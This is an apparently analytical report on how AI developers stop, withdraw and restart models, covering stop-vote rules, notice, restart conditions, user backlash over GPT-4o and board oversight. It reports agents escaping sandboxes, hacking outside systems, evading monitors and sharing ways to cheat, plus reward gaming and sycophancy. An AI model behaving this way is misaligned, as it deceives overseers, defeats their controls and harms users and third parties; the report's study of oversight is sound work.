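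The later decision on GPT-6.1 Astra was simpler. OpenAI shelved the release planned for October after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, as the Wall Street Journal reported in September. OpenAI has since confirmed that it held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Customers lost an expected improvement but no service they already relied on, which makes withholding a model much easier than withdrawing one. Neither Astra decision shows how OpenAI would act if the danger appeared after release.

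### One officer or several

A company also has to decide how many people must agree before a stop takes effect. Suppose five officers judge each alert independently. Each wrongly votes to stop 5% of the time when there is no danger, and recognises a real danger 70% of the time.

If any one of them may order a stop, a false stop occurs unless all five judge correctly, so its probability is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 22.6%. A real danger gets past them only if all five miss it, so they catch 1 − 0.3⁵, or 99.8%. If at least three must agree, the probability of catching a real danger is the sum of the chances that exactly three, four or five officers recognise it:

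10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 83.7%

The same calculation with 5% instead of 70% gives false stops of 0.1%. The last two columns of the table show the results when the officers rely on the same monitor.

| Votes needed to stop | False stops, independent officers | Dangers caught, independent officers | False stops, shared monitor | Dangers caught, shared monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
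| Any one of five | 22.6% | 99.8% | 8.9% | 75.0% |
| Two of five | 2.3% | 96.9% | 4.1% | 75.0% |
| Three of five | 0.1% | 83.7% | 4.0% | 74.8% |

The best rule depends on how rare real dangers are and how much worse a missed stop is than a false one. If ten out of 1,000 alerts are real and the officers judge independently, letting any one officer stop the model leads to about 224 false stops and almost no missed dangers. Requiring two votes cuts the false stops to 22 but misses 0.3 dangers on average. Requiring three leaves about one false stop but misses 1.6 dangers on average.

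Requiring three votes instead of two therefore avoids 21 false stops but misses 1.3 more dangers. This is worth doing only if a missed danger is less than about 16 times as harmful as a false stop. Letting one officer decide is better than requiring two only if a missed danger is more than about 700 times as harmful as a false stop. That may well be true of a possible catastrophe, but it is not true of a flaw that occasionally produces offensive text.

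This assumes that the officers make mistakes independently, which is unlikely if they are looking at the same screen. For the shared-monitor columns, suppose that the monitor misleads all five officers into seeing a danger in 4% of harmless cases, and gives none of them any sign of the danger in 25% of dangerous cases. Their other mistakes are rarer, so each officer still votes to stop in 5% of harmless cases and 70% of dangerous ones. A third vote now achieves almost nothing, and no rule catches more than 75% of the dangers.

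OpenAI's staff made a shared mistake of this kind. Mediafax reports that in some cases the company's reviewers took an agent's failure to find the information it was looking for as a sign that it had not got out, although its requests had reached outside services. Having five reviewers would not have helped if they all made that assumption.

Extra reviewers help more if they look at different evidence and record their views before talking to each other. But they must eventually talk. The problem in July was that the people handling the server failure didn't know about the message board, though another team did.

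### Stop-work authority for all staff

O'Brien and colleagues offer two companies' practices as models for sharing shutdown authority. Toyota let any assembly worker halt production by pulling the Andon cord, and Amazon lets customer-support agents withdraw a product after reports of defects. They also describe the COVID-19 vaccine trials, which either the company or an independent safety board could pause after a participant fell ill. Regulators then reviewed the recommendation on whether to restart.

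An AI developer could adopt the same arrangement for its research, so that any engineer could stop a suspicious run but only a few people could approve restarting it. This might have helped at OpenAI in late May, when staff had already seen agents reach the internet. They could have halted the run while somebody looked into it, without first persuading a senior manager that the behaviour was important.

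False alarms become more likely as more employees gain the authority to order a stop. If 100 employees each have a 1% chance of wrongly stopping a harmless run, and they judge independently, there is a 63% chance that at least one will stop it. The authority works best when a stop is small and easy to reverse. For example, a company could let one employee pause a single training run for an hour, but require at least two senior officers to approve a withdrawal affecting thousands of customers. One officer could act alone if the danger were so severe and immediate that waiting for the second could be disastrous.

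People who have the authority to order a stop may not use it. Perez describes the death of a man who fell and got caught in an escalator at a station near Boston in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, which was available to all of them. Employees of an AI company have more to worry about than those riders did, since the run they stop may belong to a powerful colleague. O'Brien and colleagues recommend training staff on likely and severe scenarios, including unfamiliar ones, which would at least make stopping a run feel like an ordinary part of the job.

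### The company as its own judge

The people who can order a stop work for the company, however it divides the authority. OpenAI's leaders make the final decisions under its framework, and its staff run the tests that show whether a model has reached a trigger. If they classify a model one level lower, the duty to safeguard it during development does not apply. Casar asked what level OpenAI had assigned to the models in the July incident, when it had done so, and who had made the decision. According to Casar, the company did not answer.

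A developer can also change its own rules. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that after the July incident and the Astra finding, OpenAI began rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. OpenAI said it was tightening the framework, and the new monitoring requirements support that. But it could just as freely have loosened its rules, as Anthropic did in February.

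The objection is weaker for the first hour of an emergency. An outside body could hardly read the logs, understand the system and reach a decision within 30 minutes, and OpenAI's own staff took far longer than that in September. OpenAI also accepted what it called great cost and delays to its research, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a company judging itself will always choose to continue. But it did so after a public embarrassment and under pressure from Congress. Internal rules may be less effective when the only people who know about a danger are those who would lose most by acting on it.

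Outsiders could at least check afterwards how well the procedure works, but they would need figures that OpenAI has not published. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the company has not disclosed how often it has used Control Room to end a job, or how many of those stops followed a false alert. Those two numbers would give a first estimate of how often the company stops work needlessly. It would be harder to estimate how often OpenAI fails to stop a run that it should have stopped, because that would also require searching the logs of the runs it allowed to continue.

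## Notice, reasons and conditions for resuming

After a developer stops a model, its customers need to know that the fault is not on their side, what they can use in the meantime and when the service may return. The developer must decide how much to explain, what evidence to keep and what would justify restarting the model. Duties on these points need not slow an emergency stop much, because most of the work comes after the model is off.

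### Notice and fallback service

O'Brien and colleagues would have the developer send the first notices during what they call the execution stage, while engineers are still containing the danger. The developer would immediately alert government agencies and other companies, and contact safety-critical customers so that they can switch to a backup. It should have sorted its customers in advance so that makers of mental-health or cybersecurity applications hear first. An email and a public announcement may be enough for individual subscribers.

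Notice mainly guards against silent restrictions. If a company weakens a model without saying so, a customer may spend days looking for a bug in its own software, and nobody can object to a change they haven't noticed. A notice takes minutes to send, but it can warn an attacker. O'Brien and colleagues point out that security teams sometimes leave an intruder undisturbed for a while to learn who they are and what they want. A developer in that position could still tell customers that the service is restricted without saying why.

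A fallback plan reduces the harm of a mistaken stop and makes a justified one easier to order. The developer can keep approved customers connected or return everyone to the previous model, and customers can switch to ordinary software or human staff. O'Brien and colleagues want contracts to require such plans where an interruption could do serious harm.

The previous model is the easiest substitute, but it may share the fault. In one scenario, a model hijacks other customers' requests to obtain more computing power. An automatic limit cuts off everyone except a few essential users, who keep getting irrelevant answers to about 15% of their requests until the security team shuts the model down completely. The company then refuses to bring back older models until it knows whether they could do the same. A hospital that relied on the model would need a backup that does not depend on the developer,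 and it would have to pay for it all year.

O'Brien and colleagues also suggest refunds or service credits, with exceptions to uptime guarantees so that developers do not restart a dangerous model to avoid penalties. But a developer that owes nothing for a safety stop has less reason to make sure the stop is necessary.

### Reasons and records

A reason is most useful if the person ordering the stop writes it down at the time, along with the evidence and why a narrower restriction would not be enough. This makes it harder for the company to pass off a commercial decision as a safety measure by picking a suitable danger afterwards. The note also protects the person who wrote it if the alarm proves false. A full explanation would take too long in an emergency, so a few sentences should be enough at first.

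Reviewers also need the underlying evidence. OpenAI's staff destroyed some in July 2026 when they accidentally wiped the agents' message board. Copying the disk first would probably have saved it, but would have delayed repairing the server. Perez found that none of the forty AI instruments surveyed fully specifies what a developer must preserve after a stop. Keeping logs also creates a security risk because they can contain customers' conversations and, after an attack, instructions for repeating it. A sensible rule would restrict who can read them and set a date for deleting them.

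### Expiry dates and reopening conditions

Gross's complaint that emergency laws tend to outlive the emergency could also apply to a stopped model if nobody is responsible for turning it back on. An expiry date ends the stop on a set day unless someone renews it and gives a reason. However, a missed meeting could then bring a dangerous model back. Automatic restoration is reasonable for a mild fault, but for a severe one it is safer to keep the model off and use the date as a deadline for deciding whether to restore it.

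The right interval between reviews depends on what the stop costs. Suppose a stop costs *c* a day, a review costs *k*, the danger lasts about *D* days and the company holds a review every *T* days. The company will hold roughly *D/T* reviews, and the model will stay off for an average of *T*/2 days after the danger has passed. The combined cost of the reviews and the extra days off, *kD/T* + *cT*/2, is lowest when *T* = √(2*kD/c*).

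If the stop cost $50,000 a day, each review cost $25,000 and the danger lasted 16 days (all invented figures), the company should hold a review every four days. If the stop cost a quarter as much, it should hold one every eight days. The formula assumes that reviewers always recognise whether the danger has passed. In practice they can be wrong, so each extra review is another chance to restart too soon.

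Reopening conditions are what the developer must show before it resumes. They guard against a restart driven by falling revenue and against indefinite delay after engineers have fixed the fault. O'Brien and colleagues recommend an extremely high bar for redeploying a model that has proved capable of causing a catastrophe, with extensive testing, ideally involving outside auditors, and retirement of the model if no fix is good enough.

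Conditions for resuming can be too narrow if the developer writes them in the first hours, when it may not yet know the whole cause. Another gap may remain after the developer closes the one that an agent used. The developer therefore needs to test more broadly as well as make the specific repair, and customers go without the service during the testing.

A restart can also be gradual. In the COVID-19 vaccine trials that O'Brien and colleagues describe, the safety board could recommend restarting, remaining paused, or restarting slowly with more testing. AstraZeneca needed approval from regulators in several countries to continue one trial, a process that O'Brien and colleagues concede was cumbersome. Anthropic restored Fable 5 in stages after the government-ordered withdrawal of June 2026.

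### Published reviews

O'Brien and colleagues want developers to find the root cause of an incident and work out why earlier checks missed it. Publishing the findings can help other companies find the same fault. Rep. Casar's office notes that Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic found that its own models had got into real computer systems, and that the earliest case, in April, had gone undetected for about three months. It later acknowledged that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. It has since added tests for such misbehaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution.

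A review takes engineers' time and can give lawyers material for a claim, so a company may be tempted to keep it narrow. OpenAI published a 37-page post-mortem on 26 August and commissioned an analysis from two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. That period leaves out late May, when one of OpenAI's teams had already noticed forbidden internet access. Those weeks matter at least as much as the attack to anyone studying missed chances to stop.

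### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and endorsed even their bad ideas. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce this behavior. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

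Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told users on Tuesday that free accounts already had the old version of GPT-4o back and paid accounts would follow. OpenAI posted its first explanation late that night, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). Willison (2025) wrote on his blog that this explanation was "relatively thin".

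OpenAI's longer account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), was much franker. OpenAI believed that several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but the company released it because users in a small trial liked it. OpenAI had no release test for flattery. It promised to add one and to block launches over such behaviour even when other results looked good. It also admitted that it had not announced the update proactively and that its release notes had explained too little.

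This was an easy case for disclosure. OpenAI had a replacement that had already served the same users, and it did not retire GPT-4o until much later. Anyone could check the repair by talking to the chatbot.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, describes faults that customers could not have seen. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Mythos Preview, then in training, because the model had begun to game its rewards. It was writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and adding excessive caveats to score well for honesty. Anthropic went back to a copy saved before the model had learned these habits and changed the training tasks.

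In April, Anthropic froze changes to its production training environments for about a month. These environments are the tasks and scoring systems it uses for reinforcement learning. Staff had been producing them faster than the company could vet them. Some runs had also accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which Anthropic avoids because it may teach a model to hide its actual reasoning.

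The conditions for ending the freeze were fairly strict. Environments had to meet an agreed specification, and each repaired one had to be recertified before being used in another training run. Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix and reinstated them only after they were fixed. But Anthropic certified its own work, and it admits that its reviewers sometimes dismissed warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training too long.

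Anthropic apparently announced neither step at the time. No customer lost service in February or April, so nobody needed urgent notice, and a company that had to announce every discarded stretch of training might discard less. Not announcing the freeze is harder to excuse, because anyone deciding how far to trust Anthropic's next models would have wanted to know that more than a tenth of the environments had problems.

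OpenAI disclosed its pauses after the Hugging Face incident sooner, but piecemeal. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that technical staff mentioned slower testing at the Black Hat security conference in early August. On 18 August the company announced the two-week pause in reinforcement learning, without giving its dates. Its largest planned run had to wait until smaller experiments produced more evidence of alignment, meaning that the model behaves as intended. OpenAI did not say how much evidence would be enough, so when it restarted the run on 28 August, outsiders could not check the results against a stated threshold.

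OpenAI was more specific about the September pause. It announced the wider pause on 25 September, five days after the agent's escape. In a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026), it promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", a condition that left the decision entirely to the company's judgement.

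OpenAI's incident report, quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, set a better test for resuming. OpenAI would first confirm that it had closed the gap, then carry out more red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. It also ruled out resuming training of the model involved, although the existing reward signal had correctly penalised what the agent did.

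OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The reported pause lasted eleven days, so it began on 20 September. Any work that continued until the wider pause was announced stopped for only about six days.

Before the restart, OpenAI had teams of its own AI agents try to break out of its research systems. According to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company found that the agents escaped their isolated environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and reported finding no internet route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors.

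The exercise was evidently rigorous enough to find real faults. But OpenAI had promised to carry out red-teaming without promising any particular result, and the word "trivially" does not rule out a route that takes some effort. Neither news report names an outside body that checked the repairs before the restart. METR and Redwood had found other weaknesses in a separate pilot review earlier in the year, but had not verified OpenAI's fixes for them.

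| Intervention | Delay before disclosure | Reason given | Test for resuming | Who verified it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o rollback, April 2025 | About a day; fuller account after four days | Excessive flattery after changes to training | Return to the previous version; new checks for later updates | OpenAI, though users could see the result |
| Anthropic's training rollback, February 2026 | About six months | Model gaming its rewards | Restart from an earlier copy with altered tasks | Anthropic |
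| Anthropic's freeze, April 2026 | Four to five months | Flawed environments; accidental training on reasoning | Agreed specification and fresh certification | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's two-week pause, summer 2026 | About a month at most | Hugging Face incident and Astra's possible hacking ability | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's largest run, on hold until 28 August 2026 | About a month at most | Same | More evidence of alignment, with no stated threshold | OpenAI |
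| OpenAI's September 2026 pause | Five days; restart announced 22 days late | Agent bypassed internet restrictions | Gap closed and further red-teaming | OpenAI, using its own agents |

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation has a stricter procedure for returning a dangerous product to service. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the 737 MAX on 13 March 2019 and lifted its order on 18 November 2020.

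After the FAA lifted the order, a binding directive still required airlines to install revised software that compared two sensors, reroute certain wiring, test the sensor system and make a check flight with each aircraft before carrying passengers. Pilots needed new training under programmes that the FAA approved. The agency had published the proposed corrections in August 2020 and invited comments, so outside engineers and pilots could object before it made them final. Boeing did much of the engineering but could not itself clear the aircraft to return to service.

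OpenAI's September conditions also paired a specific repair with further testing, but OpenAI both proposed and accepted the corrections. Without any new law, it could have published its test results before restarting or asked an outside reviewer to confirm the fixes. Either step would have made the claim of safety easier to believe, though OpenAI could still have overruled the reviewer.

The FAA's record is also a reason not to trust an authority too much. It certified the MAX after leaving much of the assessment to Boeing's employees, and it grounded the aircraft later than China and the European Union did. The grounding lasted twenty months, which would be a very long suspension for an AI model.

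Knowing what to repair is harder. Engineers could trace the crashes to a particular piece of software and show that the new version behaved differently. OpenAI can confirm that it has closed a gap in a network, but it is much harder to show that a model will not look for another gap. When Anthropic resumed most of its training, it was still investigating why its models had acted as they did.

### When the reason is itself dangerous

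The main objection to publishing full reasons is that they may help someone repeat the attack. For example, in break-out tests before the October restart, OpenAI's agents found that a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data-compression tool, could let attackers run their own code on affected systems. Brotli's developers had fixed the error in the source code in February, before anyone knew it created a security risk, but had not yet released a new version. A complete public account at that point would have revealed the flaw to attackers while many systems were still exposed.

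Software companies already have a procedure for this, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The finder privately tells the affected suppliers, gives them time to repair the flaw and publishes afterwards. In this case the public record of the flaw followed OpenAI's report to Brotli, and updated versions are now available. O'Brien and colleagues suggest using the procedure for AI models too, but they note that software companies mostly warn their own customers, while an AI developer may have to discuss its weaknesses with competitors. They think this may require outside incentives, such as regulation.

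A developer that needs to keep a flaw secret can still tell the public at once what it has stopped and roughly what danger it fears. It can give the evidence in confidence to an outside reviewer, who can check whether the reason is genuine. OpenAI had a good reason to withhold the details of Brotli, but it could have announced on 1 October that training had resumed.

The delay in giving reasons needs a deadline, because companies have other motives for silence. In May 2026, OpenAI agents used a German-language site for programmers as a message board to share ways to cheat on tasks and get around the company's restrictions. The Next Web, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI officials knew of the incident for weeks but kept it quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face breach. Two people searching the open web for signs of rogue agents uncovered it in late August. Security researchers commonly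 give a supplier ninety days to fix a flaw before they publish it. A developer could accept a similar limit on withholding its reasons and let the outside reviewer extend it only if the danger had not been fixed.

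## Pressure from customers and users

Customers can restrain a developer only if they notice that a service has gone or got worse, blame the developer rather than their own software, and conclude that the developer had no good reason for the change. Some must then complain or take their money elsewhere, and the developer must expect the same reaction the next time it considers stopping a model.

In 1970, the economist Albert Hirschman used the terms exit and voice for two ways that dissatisfied customers respond to an organisation. Exit means leaving, and voice means trying to persuade the organisation to change. When customers leave, a company loses revenue but does not learn from their departure what went wrong. Customers who complain tell the company what the problem is, but it can ignore them if it does not expect them to leave.

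Threatening to leave puts little pressure on a developer if customers have no comparable product or would find it hard to switch. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) cites research suggesting that people who cannot take their data with them have less bargaining power when a service changes. A chatbot's users may have years of conversations stored with one company. A business may have tested hundreds of prompts on one model and would have to test them again on another.

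Customers' judgement of a developer's reasons for a shutdown is even less reliable, because they can see the outage but not the test results behind it. They can accept a needless shutdown because they believe a false safety claim, or punish a company for a justified one because they doubt its explanation.

### The removal of GPT-4o

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, after GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. It removed several other older models from ChatGPT at the same time. Willison (2025) pointed out in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that users lost the old models as soon as their accounts received GPT-5, with no transition period.

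This withdrawal was a product decision, not an emergency intervention. A spokesperson told VentureBeat that GPT-5 would replace the other models so that users would not have to choose one for each task. OpenAI also kept selling GPT-4o through its API for software developers, so it probably did not consider the model too dangerous to run.

The reversal took about a day. Around noon California time on 8 August, Altman wrote on Reddit that GPT-4o would return for subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the $20-a-month plan. On 12 August he announced that all paying users had it back, and promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. GPT-4.5, which he said used a lot of computing hardware, remained available only on the $200-a-month plan.

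Platformer's *My dinner with Altman* describes the protest as the largest user backlash in OpenAI's history. Altman told reporters at the dinner that the company had "screwed some things up in the rollout", though he maintained that very few people had intense relationships with a model. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that not keeping GPT-4o available for a time was "a miss", according to TechBriefly (2025). OpenAI conceded that it had removed the old model too abruptly, but Altman still held that GPT-5 was the better one.

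### Who protested

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English-language posts on X that carried the hashtag #keep4o between 6 and 14 August 2025. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and two researchers read and coded every post. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described relying on it, mostly for work. Some posts did both.

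Lai also used lists of words and phrases to find 72 posts in which users said that OpenAI had taken a choice away or forced the change on them. Of these, 31% also made demands about rights, consent or having a say, compared with 15% of the other posts. Expressions of grief and betrayal were not reliably more common in the 72 posts. The whole difference in demands came from 31 posts with strong words such as "forced", so the result is only suggestive. If it holds more generally, people object to the way a company removes a model as well as to losing it. A developer that has to withdraw a model could then anger fewer people by letting customers choose between fallback models.

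Wu's study is much larger, covering 61,846 original posts in 38 languages, published by 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in August 2025, so roughly one account posted for every 110,000 users, though many unhappy people never post. Wu classified the posts with GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of the model in dispute, and 23% of those with usable text fit none of the themes.

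Neither study found much discussion of leaving. Only 2.3% of the usable posts in Wu's collection were mainly about alternatives. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 28% argued that nothing else was equivalent. Lai thinks many users saw their companion as inseparable from OpenAI's service, so that recreating it elsewhere made no sense to them and protest was the only response left.

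That may be right, but the hashtag is a poor place to look for people who left, since someone who had moved to a rival had little reason to keep posting #keep4o. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* reports that some commenters said they had cancelled, but it doesn't show how many did. Altman told the reporters at dinner that API revenue had roughly doubled in the 48 hours after GPT-5's release. That is weak evidence on whether users left, because API customers had never lost GPT-4o.

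Such a small group of people probably succeeded because OpenAI could easily give in. It was already running the model for API customers, and its stated reason for the removal was convenience, which is hard to defend to customers who say they prefer the old arrangement.

### The second retirement

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It had brought the model back after an earlier protest, but this time it went ahead with the retirement. Wu found that posting peaked around the retirement date, well after the earlier protest.

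OpenAI (2026) explained that newer models offered more control over warmth and style, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. OpenAI had restored GPT-4o only for paying users, so if the 0.1% is a share of all users, the share among people who could select it was higher. And 0.1% of 700 million users would be 700,000 people. But OpenAI evidently no longer expected to lose much by disappointing them, which seems to have mattered more than the number of complaints.

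Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users prepared their own substitutes before the deadline. The API was only a partial substitute. Four days after the retirement, OpenAI removed the API version that followed updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. Wu reports that the latest fixed version still available dated from November 2024, before some of the changes that users had become attached to.

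The August protest does seem to have had a lasting effect on notice.

| Removal from ChatGPT | Announced | Took effect | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and other older models | 7 August 2025 | From 7 August 2025 | None |
| GPT-4o, second removal | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 | 15 days |
| GPT-4.5 | 28 May 2026 | 27 June 2026 | 30 days |
| o3 | 28 May 2026 | 26 August 2026 | 90 days |

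Fifteen days was not obviously the "plenty of notice" that Altman had promised, but the later notice periods in OpenAI's release notes were longer. According to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*, some organisations get even more time because they can switch on selected older models for a limited transition period. These better terms are unsurprising, since losing a large customer costs OpenAI more than losing an individual subscriber.

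People can object to a model's withdrawal even when the developer announces it in advance. Anthropic announced the retirement of three Claude 3 models in May 2025 and shut off access two months later. On 2 August about 200 people held a mock funeral for Claude 3 in a San Francisco warehouse, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*.

### What the case can show about emergencies

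The GPT-4o case shows how quickly users notice a withdrawal, which users object, and what a company will concede when it loses little by doing so. But OpenAI had not announced a serious danger, so the case cannot show how customers would have reacted to such an announcement or whether OpenAI would then have kept the model offline.

GPT-4o did have safety problems, however. Days before removing it, OpenAI had acknowledged that the model sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. One Reddit user, whose post received 10,000 upvotes, credited the model with helping them through anxiety and depression. The post is evidence that the model had real value, and withdrawing such support without warning could hurt someone. But a person who had become unhealthily dependent on the model might write much the same post, so some of the loudest demands to restore a model may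 come from people it is harming.

Users had pushed in the opposite direction in April 2025, when they complained about the flattering update. They could judge that fault well because they could see it in the answers. Dependency develops slowly and is harder for the person concerned to recognise, so complaints are much less reliable as evidence of it.

A restriction in September 2025 was closer to a safety intervention. OpenAI had said that it would send some sensitive conversations to a different kind of model, regardless of which model the user had selected. On 27 September Turley confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models mid-chat when the topic was emotional. Wu classed 4,540 posts, about 8% of those with usable text, as mainly about changes to routing, safety mechanisms and other settings. Many of these posts complained that the model had become more rigid or less capable.

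Subscribers who had chosen a particular model could fairly complain when OpenAI switched them to another one mid-conversation. But they could not tell whether the switch protected vulnerable people, because OpenAI held the data. The campaign treated a safety measure much like a commercial one.

### Business customers after the June 2026 outage

Business customers lost access more abruptly in June 2026, when Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide under a government order. Anthropic said it had about 90 minutes to comply. Complaining to Anthropic could achieve little because the government had made the decision, and discussion turned to how customers could depend less on the company.

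NDTV collected advice from Indian technology executives. Chandrakant Agrawal, who runs AppSquadz, recommended buying from several suppliers and listing every business process that depends on AI. He also suggested an abstraction layer, software between a company's programs and the model that lets engineers switch to another supplier's model. Ashish Tandon of Indusface advised companies to seek contractual protection and to assume they could lose anything they bought from a single source. Amit Relan of mFilterIt argued for building AI capabilities at home.

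These are recommendations, not measurements of what companies did. A second supplier is worth paying for only if it costs less than the outage losses it would prevent. Suppose a business loses $20,000 for each day without its model and expects three such days a year. If the second supplier would prevent 80% of the loss, it is worth up to $48,000 a year. That has to cover integration, regular testing and any standby fee, so a smaller business might sensibly accept the risk.

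The backup is worth less if both suppliers may stop at the same time. If half of the outages affected both suppliers, the backup in the example would be worth only $24,000. O'Brien and colleagues describe a scenario in which a leaked model helps attackers defeat one company's filters, and the industry holds emergency meetings about whether to withdraw other models too. Buying from two American companies also offers limited protection against an order from the American government.

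When customers have a second supplier, a stop harms them less, so an early stop is easier to justify. But they can also leave for good more easily, so the developer may expect to lose more by stopping. In the threshold model, society's threshold for a stop would fall while the developer's would rise. The developer loses less if customers return once the service resumes, as they might if they routinely use several suppliers.

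### How markets punish a withdrawal

There is little evidence on how large the commercial penalty is. O'Brien and colleagues cite a review of how reputation is tied to financial loss in transport-equipment recalls, and research on how reimbursing customers changes the damage to a company's reputation, but they do not report the size of either effect.

Figures from other industries would be hard to apply to AI developers. When a carmaker's share price falls after a recall, investors are reacting to the news of the defect as well as to the recall. Only the reaction to the recall discourages a company from acting, because the defect exists whether or not the company recalls the car. To separate the two, a study would have to compare companies that recalled their products promptly with companies that had similar faults but did not. Most car owners also get their car back after a repair, whereas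 users of a withdrawn AI model may never get it back.

Failures can also be very expensive. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in under an hour in 2012 because of a software fault. Knight bore that loss itself, so it had every reason to stop the software as fast as it could. An AI developer has less incentive to do so if most of the harm would fall on strangers.

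Permanent departures may cost a developer more than the interruption itself. A hypothetical developer that earns $10 million a day from a model would lose $50 million in sales during a five-day shutdown. If customers who provide 3% of its revenue moved to a competitor for two years, it would lose another $219 million. A company might therefore hesitate over a shutdown that it could easily afford if every customer came back.

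### Why the pressure can deter necessary stops

O'Brien and colleagues worry that losses like these will make developers hesitate to pull a widely used model. A withdrawal can also damage a developer's reputation and, if its contracts do not clearly allow withdrawals, expose it to legal claims.

Competition makes this worse. A cautious developer that withdraws a model loses customers to a less cautious one that keeps selling a comparable model, at least until a serious incident damages the competitor's reputation. A developer may also doubt that withdrawing its model will achieve much if openly published models are about to reach the same abilities. Companies in competition can also be tempted to play down risks before release, which leaves more dangers for emergency action to deal with.

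A strong objection to relying on customers as a check is that their pressure is greatest when many people depend on a model, no alternative is quite as good, and they can't see the danger. In those conditions, a developer may be slow to order even a necessary stop. The GPT-4o protest doesn't show how often this happens, because OpenAI wasn't facing an emergency.

O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers include a contract clause permitting deployment corrections and tell the public to expect them. Customers who have agreed that a service may be stopped are less likely to sue or feel betrayed if it is. Large businesses can negotiate over such a clause, but individual subscribers generally have to accept standard terms.

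Public promises need similar care. After the protest, OpenAI promised to stop removing older models without warning, according to TechBriefly, whose report mentions no exception for danger. Platformer recommended at least several months' notice unless there was a risk of catastrophic harm. That exception would let a developer act at once without breaking its promise, and customers could still question whether the danger had been that serious.

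If a contract clause only permits withdrawal, a customer harmed by a careless withdrawal would have no grounds for complaint under the contract. A better clause would also specify which dangers justify withdrawal, how soon the developer must explain its decision, what compensation it owes customers and who hears their objections. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers could give credits to individual subscribers and pay commercial customers for business losses.

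Even a well-written contract does not prevent all the harm from a shutdown or withdrawal. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a company building on the model may ignore a contractual duty to maintain a backup, or build one that fails when needed. Its own customers, who never agreed to the clause, then lose the service.

They also suggest that developers could share the cost of a withdrawal, as shipowners do through mutual insurance associations called protection and indemnity clubs. Members would pay into a fund that covered part of the loss when one of them had to withdraw a model. This would reduce the advantage of a rival that kept selling, if that rival had also joined. It would also make careless withdrawals cheaper, so the club would have to examine the evidence for each one before paying.

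## Directors, employees and investors

A developer's directors, employees and large investors may know about the danger before a shutdown, while customers usually learn of the shutdown when the service fails. They also have stronger ways to respond than customers do. Directors can approve a stop, delay a release or replace the managers who made the decision. Employees can refuse to carry out an order, resign or take their evidence outside the company. Investors can withhold new money or, if they have enough votes, replace directors.

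A few engineers can switch off a model, so one colleague's refusal seldom prevents a shutdown. But building a new model takes hundreds of specialists, and if a company's staff all refuse to work, development stops even if managers want it to continue.

Investors in a listed company can't easily take their money back. A shareholder who sells passes the shares to someone else, although selling can lower the share price, which makes it more expensive for the company to raise money and pay staff in shares. An investor that has promised future funding on conditions has more leverage because it can withhold the money. Investors can also raise an alarm, as Amazon reportedly did over Fable 5.

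### What the boards can order

OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Altman was one of its first members but left the committee that year, and Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. OpenAI said that under the new arrangement, managers would brief the committee on the safety evaluations of major models. The committee and the full board could delay a release until managers had dealt with their concerns.

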